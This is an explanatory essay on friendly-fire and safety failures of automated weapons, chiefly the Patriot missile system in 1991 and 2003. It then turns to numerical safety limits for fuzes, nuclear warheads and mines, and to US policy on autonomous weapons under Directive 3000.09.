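The errors in Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence missile system, began in the computer, whereas the computers on USS Vincennes measured the airliner's climb correctly and the crew misreported it. In February 1991 a rounding error stopped a Patriot battery from firing at an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 Americans. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system falsely reported enemy missiles.

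### What the crew decides

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers, and about six batteries make up a battalion, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The radar sends out pulses, and the computer combines successive echoes into a track with a height, speed and direction. It then classifies the track by comparing it with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. The description of a hostile missile covers its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The classification appears as a symbol on the operator's screen.

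*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In both modes, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

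Hawley asked an engineer where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where a wrong classification is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

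That changed when the Army adapted Patriot to shoot down ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley's main complaint is that this mode gives the crew few points at which to influence what the computer does.

### How a clock error of a third of a second built up

Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, moving often to avoid detection and running for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia the Army put batteries in permanent positions and left them running for days.

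When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next and examined only a small window around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the window confirmed that the object was a Scud, and the computer ignored echoes outside it. The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and on the time, which the computer counted in whole tenths of a second since its last restart.

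To get seconds, the computer had to multiply the count by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is an endless repeating fraction, 0.000110011…, just as one third is in decimal. The computer worked with only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. Over a hundred hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the loss grew to about 0.34 seconds. The error would cancel out if the computer subtracted one such time from another, so another part of the calculation presumably used a more accurate time. GAO does not explain this step.

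| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the window had shifted so far that the Scud was outside it. The distances in the table imply a Scud flying at 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift after 100 hours would be nearer 575 metres. At either speed, a battery that had run for 100 hours had run for five times the 20-hour limit.

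On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The computer searched for it in the wrong place, the battery did not fire, and the missile hit an army barracks. The strike killed 28 people and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97.

The clock error removed any chance the battery had of intercepting the Scud, but it might have missed even with an accurate clock. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two of the Army's main documents did not support its project manager's claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 per cent of the Scuds.

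### What the Army knew, and when

The Army had evidence of the fault two weeks before the strike. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received data from them that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

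Programmers had corrected the software by 16 February. The new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

The crew could have managed without the new software by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for eight hours or more, and they did not use the Israeli figures to work out how long it could run safely. The window shifted 20 per cent in eight hours, so it would shift 50 per cent in 20 hours, enough for the system to lose the Scud. On 21 February the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long that was. The battery at Dhahran began its last run at about the time of this message or a little before.

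The warning would have been useful if it had specified how often to restart the system. If crews had restarted it every eight hours, the window would probably still have contained the Scud. The computer was already counting the time since the last restart, so programmers could also have made it display a warning. An automatic restart would have been riskier, since a Scud might arrive during the 90 seconds it took, but Dhahran's six batteries could have taken turns restarting.

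Anyone who fields an autonomous weapon could easily copy this remedy. A developer who tests a drone only on 20-minute flights has little evidence about how it will behave after two hours. The developer should state 20 minutes as an operating limit, preferably one that the drone itself displays or enforces. Commanders should treat a longer flight as a new use.

### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used Patriot to defend against ballistic missiles. Patriot was not assigned to defend against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

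*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The second jet had just begun its descent when a nearby Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The system queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

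The crew had followed the rules of engagement, and the computer had worked as programmed. Its programmers had written the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to cover those from all over the world, which made them so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria carry a risk too, because intelligence about an enemy's weapons can be wrong.

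The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it had worked. Investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, and some failures of that kind produced no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it because they thought theirs was working.

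The Patriot battery could also have queried the jet in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. But the missing codes may not have made much difference, since a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of who was flying where, and the inquiry thought that with it they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken IFF. The poor connection may also be why they lacked the Mode 1 IFF codes. If so, the late shipment weakened both the crew's view of air traffic and their IFF checks, which planners might have counted as separate safeguards.

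The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly and fire early, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not false alarms. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have got the crew killed.

### The F/A-18

Commanders reacted to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

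Two days after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, according to *Machine Failing*. Nobody was hurt. One pilot said afterwards that there was now one radar fewer to target friendly aircraft, which Patriots had often been locking on to.

About a week later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* describes a theory that several Patriot radars close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile turned on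 its seeker as it neared the predicted position, found a Navy F/A-18 there, and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

This was mode confusion. An order to make the launchers "ready" had its ordinary meaning in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Commanders had introduced standby as a safeguard only days before, but it made a routine order lethal. It would have been safer to return the system to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher left standby, so that somebody still had to authorise the shot. This might have delayed the response to a real ballistic missile by a few seconds.

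An army that discovers a fault in its autonomous weapons during a war will be tempted to add a similar safeguard overnight. It may not have time for the full reassessment that Boeing should have made when it extended MCAS. But if ordinary operators tried the new procedure on a simulator for an hour, they might discover that an order now has a second meaning.

The two main accounts differ on how the computer erred. The Defense Science Board writes that the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the system never classified the F/A-18, because it was tracking a target that did not exist and the aircraft was nearby. If Hawley is right, even a perfect IFF system on the jet might not have helped, since the battery had no reason to query an aircraft it was not aiming at.

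### Two shots out of eleven

Patriot batteries engaged eleven targets in the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Board counts eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The other two were the Tornado and the F/A-18, so 18 per cent of the engagements hit friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three in twelve, but that figure includes the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

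The same record looks much better when measured against the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was one shoot-down for every 20,500, although many probably never came near a Patriot. The share of shots that hit friendly aircraft was high because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the system had made the same two mistakes, that share would have been about 1 per cent.

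Both figures are correct, but either one alone would mislead a buyer. A seller could truthfully advertise a classifier as right about 99.995 per cent of flights, even though nearly one in five of its shots would hit a friendly aircraft. Estimating the danger of an autonomous weapon therefore requires knowing how many harmless objects it will examine for each real target. For a drone that searches roads for military vehicles, that number could be very large.

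The Board similarly noted that with 60 batteries and so many flights, there were millions of chances to confuse friend with enemy, so even a very rare IFF failure was likely to kill somebody. Mode 4 failures were not rare, and the system had done badly in many training exercises. The Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a proper repair.

### Hawley's explanation: trust, known faults and drills

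The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, sent an email about vigilance. Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley was not surprised by the shoot-downs. In 1992 he had written a paper on what automation research implied for air defence, and had advised the Army against relying on automatic mode. He recalls a member of the Army's own investigation telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

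His first criticism is that the Army trusted the automation uncritically. Crews had reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but the Army was proud of Patriot after the war and became complacent. Some of this pride may have been misplaced from the start, given the doubts about Patriot's success against Scuds.

Second, the Army knew that Patriot had misclassified aircraft and did not correct the problem. Hawley writes that the same kind of incident had occurred in operational tests before 2003. *Machine Failing* cites Scharre's more specific finding that testers had seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither fixed the fault nor covered it in operator training.

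Hawley's third charge is that the Army cut training after 1991 and put less experienced people in the control stations. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". An operator who has only practised the steps of an engagement can carry them out quickly, but has learned little about when the computer is likely to be wrong. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, even if the regulations still call it supervised.

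This explanation fits the findings of experiments on automation bias, and it comes from someone who warned the Army in advance. But it is also a personal account by a man whose warnings the Army did not heed, and he admits that his field can predict what kinds of error people will make much better than when or how often.

He wants longer and more demanding training, but he doubts that any training can make people reliable supervisors of a system like this. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for that job. If he is right, a better-trained crew would catch more mistakes but could not serve as the main safeguard. He still accepts automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people deciding each shot.

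### Ding's explanation: how the military buys software

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, places the cause much earlier, in the contracts and specifications. The Pentagon traditionally buys software by the waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements first and users try the program only near the end, as happened with Aegis. Ding argues that this produces confusing controls, leaves weaknesses undiscovered, and makes those that testers do find hard to remove.

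Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding also cites a study of military aviation accidents, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage, before any operator had touched the equipment.

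Hawley and Ding agree more than their different emphases suggest. Hawley also criticises the waterfall model, and Ding relies heavily on Hawley's writing and on an interview with him. Their agreement is therefore little stronger as evidence than Hawley's testimony alone, though the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently support parts of their account.

### Which explanation fits which accident

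Ding explains the fault behind the Dhahran disaster well. The people who maintained the software did not know how soldiers were using it. A developer who had spent a week with a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia would have seen that the system ran day and night.

But he goes too far in claiming that better organisation within the Army could not have prevented the deaths. Programmers had the correction ready five days after the Israeli data arrived, and they changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so they were not following a rigid waterfall process. The Army failed to deliver the correction in time or to tell crews how often to restart the system. These were organisational failures, and closer contact between soldiers and programmers in the 1980s would not necessarily have prevented them.

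In the Tornado case, Ding better explains the broad classification criteria, since no operator wrote them, while Hawley better explains why the crew accepted the result. Ding argues that even experienced operators could have done little with so little time and information. But the British found that a delay would probably have led to a new classification, and a crew taught to expect false alarms might have waited a little longer. Neither theory has much to do with the fault in the Tornado's IFF or the equipment still in transit.

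Hawley also better explains the order that led the system to fire on the F/A-18, which an officer gave without understanding what it would do in automatic mode. But commanders needed the standby arrangement only because they had no other way to pause automatic mode, and that was the result of a design decision made decades earlier. Ding concedes that the false track best fits a third theory, "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems fail through interactions that nobody foresaw.

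We cannot tell from Patriot's history which cause mattered more, because the Army had both problems throughout. To separate them, we would need to study a weapon developed with constant advice from operators but used by poorly trained crews, or one developed without that advice but used by well-trained crews.

Ding's evidence for his remedy comes from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force planned flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The program began to fail because there were so many flights, and the unit fixed it within 12 hours with help from users. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. A planning tool is also a much easier case than a missile system, because a dispatcher can notice a bad schedule before an aircraft takes off. Frequent updates to a weapon would also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Involving operators in the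 design before the system is built avoids that problem, and is probably the more useful half of his advice.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the particular shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, but fortunately Iraq launched no more of them. Patriot did not fire again in that war, so the absence of further shoot-downs is almost no evidence that the system had become safer.

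The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing radar data better, and giving operators more control. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that this work was under way. The check after take-off is a particularly good idea because it tests the whole IFF chain in flight, whereas the ground test had missed the fault.

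The Army modified Patriot's software and displays and added another layer of oversight to firing decisions. According to Hawley, the Army also accepted that the system can be wrong, which he considers perhaps the most important change. Instructors began to use scenarios like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

There is little evidence that these measures worked. The Pentagon's test office wrote in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, its review for 2005, that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The office recommended buying one or two more simulators as soon as possible and testing Patriot in large exercises with many types of aircraft. In a flight test that November, a battery fired an extra missile because it had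 received a false signal that a launch had failed, and all three missiles missed.

Twelve years later, in 2017, Hawley's assessment was still mostly negative. He wrote that training was not substantially longer and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests the Army had reduced the problem without solving it, though Hawley gives no numbers.

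CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti forces had mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. Patriot was suspected at first, but ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles. Air Data News describes this as a preliminary finding. If it holds, the incident was, like the Vincennes shoot-down, a case of human misidentification, and it does not show that Patriot has failed to improve.

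Good evidence of improvement would take a long time to collect in combat. By the 3/*n* rule, an army would need about 61,500 friendly sorties without a shoot-down to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below that of 2003. The aircraft would have to fly near batteries that were free to fire, in conditions as confusing as those of 2003. Simulators could supply the encounters much sooner, but only if they reproduced the broken IFF sets, missing codes and false tracks of a real campaign.

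## Fuzes, warheads and mines: weapons that already have numerical safety limits

The Patriot missiles that destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003 attacked the wrong targets, but they did not explode in their launchers. Engineers have worked to prevent premature explosions for more than a century, and they now design to numerical limits. Official rules limit how often a shell arms itself in storage, how likely a nuclear warhead is to detonate in a plane crash, and how many scattered mines still work after four months.

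### How a fuze stays safe until after launch

A fuze is the part of a shell, bomb or missile that sets off the explosive. Before launch, a barrier or a break in a circuit keeps it from doing so. When the fuze arms, it removes the barrier or closes the circuit, and an impact or another trigger can then set off the explosive.

Fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to going off by mistake, according to Redington's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a US Army presentation. Designers in the Second World War began to require two mechanisms. The Pentagon last revised its fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, in 2017 and revalidated it in 2023 (*MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1*).

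The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming by itself and each released by a different physical event. Designers should avoid using events that the fuze might also encounter before launch. At least one feature must respond to an event that happens only after the munition has started to move.

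In a typical artillery shell, acceleration in the barrel releases the first lock, and the spin from the barrel's spiral grooves releases the second. A shell that falls off a truck gets a hard jolt but does not spin thousands of times a minute, so the second lock stays in place. The two events must be truly different, so the Army's fuze safety board does not accept velocity and acceleration as a pair, according to guidance presented through the industry association NDIA.

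The Department of Defense also requires an arming delay, which keeps the fuze unarmed until the munition is too far away to hurt the people who fired it. If a shell travels at 800 metres a second and the safe distance is 100 metres, the delay must last at least an eighth of a second.

The standard limits failures in each phase:

| Phase | Fuzes that may arm too early | Fuzes that may explode too early |
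|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| In the gun barrel or launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| From there to a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As few as practical |

The limits on arming are probably looser in the later phases because those phases last only moments, while a shell may spend decades in storage, and because a fuze that arms too early still needs a trigger before it explodes.

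### Calculating one in a million

By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would have to test three million fuzes without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Engineers instead draw a fault tree, the kind of analysis that Boeing skipped for MCAS, and estimate how often each part fails. Two independent locks that each fail once in 1,000 times would meet the limit because, as with the lift's two ropes, the chance of both failing together is one in a million.

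Software is hard to include in such a calculation because nobody knows its failure rate. Redington describes a way around this problem by assuming that the software always fails. Suppose a mechanical barrier that does not depend on the program opens too early in only one fuze in a million. Even if the program wrongly sends the command to explode every time, the risk is still one in a million, and nobody has to analyse the code.

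This would work for a drone with a neural network on board if the network cannot move the barrier. Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, explained how the Army planned to enforce such a separation. Designers would have to isolate the safety features from the rest of the munition. If they could not, any software that helped to release those features would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the fuze standard.

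The standard's two physical events may not suit some drones, however. A quadcopter's gentle take-off resembles being lifted out of a box, so designers would have to find other signs of a real launch, such as sustained airspeed. The calculations also depend on engineers thinking of every way a part can fail. Redington mentions certified components that failed because of the mark showing they had passed inspection.

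### Goldsboro, 1961

Nuclear weapons must meet two conflicting demands. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. Each extra safety switch makes an accident less likely but could also stop the weapon from working in a war.

Crews kept the nuclear material out of the first American nuclear bombs until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Weaver describes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* how designers began sealing the material inside the weapons in the late 1950s, which made them quicker to use. After that, only switches and similar devices prevented an accidental detonation.

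On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a formerly classified review of what happened to one of them. The twisting fuselage pulled out a pin that the crew would have removed with a cord in an attack. As the bomb fell, its generator supplied power, its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, its timer ran and its batteries came on. When it hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not detonate because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

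The second bomb's parachute failed, and its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the bomb's safety switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Sources disagree on whether the bomb's conventional explosive went off.

The first bomb's last switch worked as intended, but it turned when it received 28 volts, which crossed wires in a damaged aircraft could supply. A film by Sandia, the weapons laboratory that studied the accident, mentions some 30 incidents in which such switches had operated inadvertently. Those incidents show that the switch was a poor choice as the only remaining barrier, though we can't calculate a probability from them without knowing how many times bombs flew without an incident.

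The other devices failed from a common cause. The aircraft's break-up pulled the pin, and the fall then set off the rest of the sequence just as a deliberate drop would have. An artillery fuze has a similar limitation, because acceleration and spin show that a gun has fired but not that anyone meant to fire it.

### Signals that an accident cannot imitate

Officials at first disagreed on how much risk to accept. Weaver recounts an early Pentagon study that assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a maximum of one accidental explosion in 125 years for atomic bombs and one in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs. By the late 1960s it was often unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

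In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, settled the definitions of the safety limits for nuclear weapons. In normal conditions, before anyone sends the signal to prepare the weapon, the chance of a nuclear detonation may be at most one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or fire, it may be at most one in a million per accident. If the conventional explosive is set off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT may also be at most one in a million. The United States still uses essentially the same limits.

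If 10,000 weapons each just met the first limit, the chance that any of them would detonate in normal conditions during their lifetimes would be about one in 100,000. A hundred accidents at the second limit would add a chance of about one in 10,000, which is ten times as much. Preventing crashes and fires would therefore reduce the total risk more than making storage safer.

Sandia's engineers could not show that existing weapons met the new limits. When they exposed parts to fire, circuit boards melted and made connections nobody had predicted. They displayed the results to visiting officials in a "burned board room". They then designed a safety system that blocks stray electricity without anyone having to predict its path.

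A barrier encloses the parts needed for detonation and keeps out electricity, including lightning. The arming signals can pass only through switches called stronglinks, which Sandia National Laboratories first designed in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). A stronglink opens only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, called the unique signal. Sandia's *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) states that the signal's purpose is to communicate intent to detonate unambiguously.

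A 20-pulse pattern, for example, would have about a million possible versions. Crossed wires can easily supply a steady 28 volts but are very unlikely to produce the right pattern, and the first wrong pattern locks the switch. A modern weapon has two stronglinks. The weapon does not store the signal for the first, and a person has to enter it. The second receives its signal when sensors detect the expected flight path.

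A hot enough fire could eventually destroy a stronglink, so designers also include weaklinks. These are parts that the weapon needs in order to detonate but that fail early, for instance by melting at a fairly low temperature. The weapon therefore stops working before the fire destroys the stronglink. This approach works because an unlaunched warhead has a clear safe state, unlike the gun of a ship under attack.

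Nobody can test a single device enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million, so designers combine several devices and multiply their failure rates. This calculation assumes that the devices fail independently, which Weaver warns is harder to ensure as a design grows more complex. The historical record could not confirm the result either, because thirty accidents without a detonation would show only that the chance of detonation per accident was probably below one in ten.

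The changes were also slow. In the late 1950s the Army resisted an extra switch on missile warheads because the switch might fail in a war. By 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the new system, only half the weapons in the stockpile had it.

An army could adapt the unique signal for drones by keeping the warhead unarmed until a person sent it a code. This would protect against a software fault launching a drone. If the operator sent the code at launch, jamming could not block it, but the operator would be authorising the mission without knowing what the drone would find.

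### Mines that have to stop working

A landmine can kill people long after a war ends, so governments have limited how long some mines may work. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments also discuss autonomous weapons. At most 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

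If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month and up to ten may still work after four months. If the backup fails independently of the main mechanism, a backup that failed in 1 per cent of mines would meet the four-month limit, since 1 per cent of 10 per cent is one in 1,000.

If the mine needs power to explode, the backup can simply be a battery that runs down. A battery that dies early may prevent the mine from destroying itself, but it also disables the mine. Here, unusually, a common cause makes the system safer. Someone still has to remove the mine, though, because it contains explosive.

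Manufacturers can test these limits. By the 3/*n* rule, testing 3,000 mines and finding none still working after 120 days would be enough to show that the rate of mines still working by then is below one in 1,000. The treaty let countries postpone compliance for up to nine years after it took effect. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, records that Belarus invoked that provision in 2004. Most countries have gone further and joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves. The National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* includes the convention's text.

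### The limit that the Pentagon dropped

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, or submunitions, over an area. Those that fail to explode can kill people years later, as mines can. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates decided that after 2018 American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Under that limit, an attack with 10,000 submunitions could leave up to 100 unexploded.

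This rule was strict on paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* quotes a description of it as an "unwaiverable requirement". Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) says it would have forced the armed forces to remove all but a tiny fraction of their cluster munitions from the active stockpile by the end of 2018.

On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the limit was due to take effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) explains that the new policy let commanders use less reliable munitions in extreme situations. The armed forces would keep their existing stock until they had better replacements, with no new deadline.

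Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said that giving up cluster munitions would have left a "critical capability gap" and risked many more military and civilian deaths in a war. He could be right, since an army without them might lose ground or fire far more ordinary shells. But the Pentagon had known about the deadline for nine years and still lacked enough reliable replacements.

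The fuze limits may have outlasted the limit on unexploded submunitions partly because armies protect their own soldiers first. MIL-STD-1316E covers failures only until friendly forces no longer need protection, while unexploded submunitions mostly threaten civilians. This is probably not the only reason, since submunitions also endanger advancing troops, and governments accepted the mine limits, which largely protect civilians.

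Timing probably mattered too. Engineers apply a fuze standard while designing a weapon, so it seldom takes away a weapon the army already relies on, whereas the 2008 policy would have removed nearly a whole class of weapons at once. The slow improvement of nuclear warheads fits this explanation, because the military kept older designs in service for decades after the new limits were set. Governments that want a numerical limit on autonomous weapons would therefore do well to agree on it before their armies depend on weapons that cannot meet it.

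### What a limit on wrong targets would have to measure

All these limits concern whether and when a weapon explodes. An engineer can drop a fuze, heat it, spin it and pass a current through it, then check whether it has armed. Field conditions also matter. Soft mud, for example, might keep a submunition from exploding, but testers can reproduce that condition.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines an accident with an autonomous weapon more broadly, to include harm to people nobody meant to harm, or harm at an unintended time or place. Fuze engineering can prevent some accidents of timing and place, but it does not address other causes UNIDIR lists, such as a civilian object that resembles a target, or circumstances that change after launch.

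Suppose a treaty allowed at most one wrong target in 1,000. Its drafters would first have to decide whether to count attacks or all the objects the weapon examines. The choice matters because Patriot's record in 2003 looked far worse per engagement than per friendly flight. They would also have to specify the test conditions, including the weather, the number of civilians nearby and the enemy's decoys. A weapon that passed could still do much worse in a different town or against a new decoy.

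Governments could more easily adapt the mine limits. They could require that a drone destroy or disarm itself if it finds no target within an hour, and that no more than one in 1,000 such drones still be able to explode after two hours. Manufacturers could test whether their drones meet these limits with existing methods. The rule would reduce the time in which a drone could attack the wrong object, but it would not make the drone better at recognising wrong objects during that hour.

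## How the United States approves and tests autonomous weapons

The Pentagon limits how often a fuze may arm too early, but its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets no limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. An under secretary of defense must oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive gives no figures. It relies on testing and on the approval of senior officials. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

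### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department revised it in January 2023, though Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the policy.

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. A person does not have to approve each attack, and the 2023 text covers weapons that need no operator once somebody has switched them on. The text never uses the phrase "in the loop", although a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". A commander who chooses where and when a weapon may attack, and what type of vehicle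 it may target, has exercised some judgment over the use of force, and the directive leaves officials to decide whether that is enough.

Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed that information. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and look for behaviour that nobody planned. If the developers change a weapon after its first operational tests, they must test it again to check that its critical safety features still work.

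Some weapons also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. They must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that somebody will monitor it in use.

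A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. A similar rule might have stopped Boeing from keeping its old hazard rating for MCAS after making the function much more powerful. But the rule only works if somebody recognises that a change is substantial. Retraining a drone's classifier on new pictures may change the drone's behaviour in ways the developers have not noticed, even if its list of targets stays the same. The directive includes no method for measuring such changes in behaviour.

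### Weapons that skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, because an operator selects their targets. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. To qualify, they must fire at equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend deployed drones.

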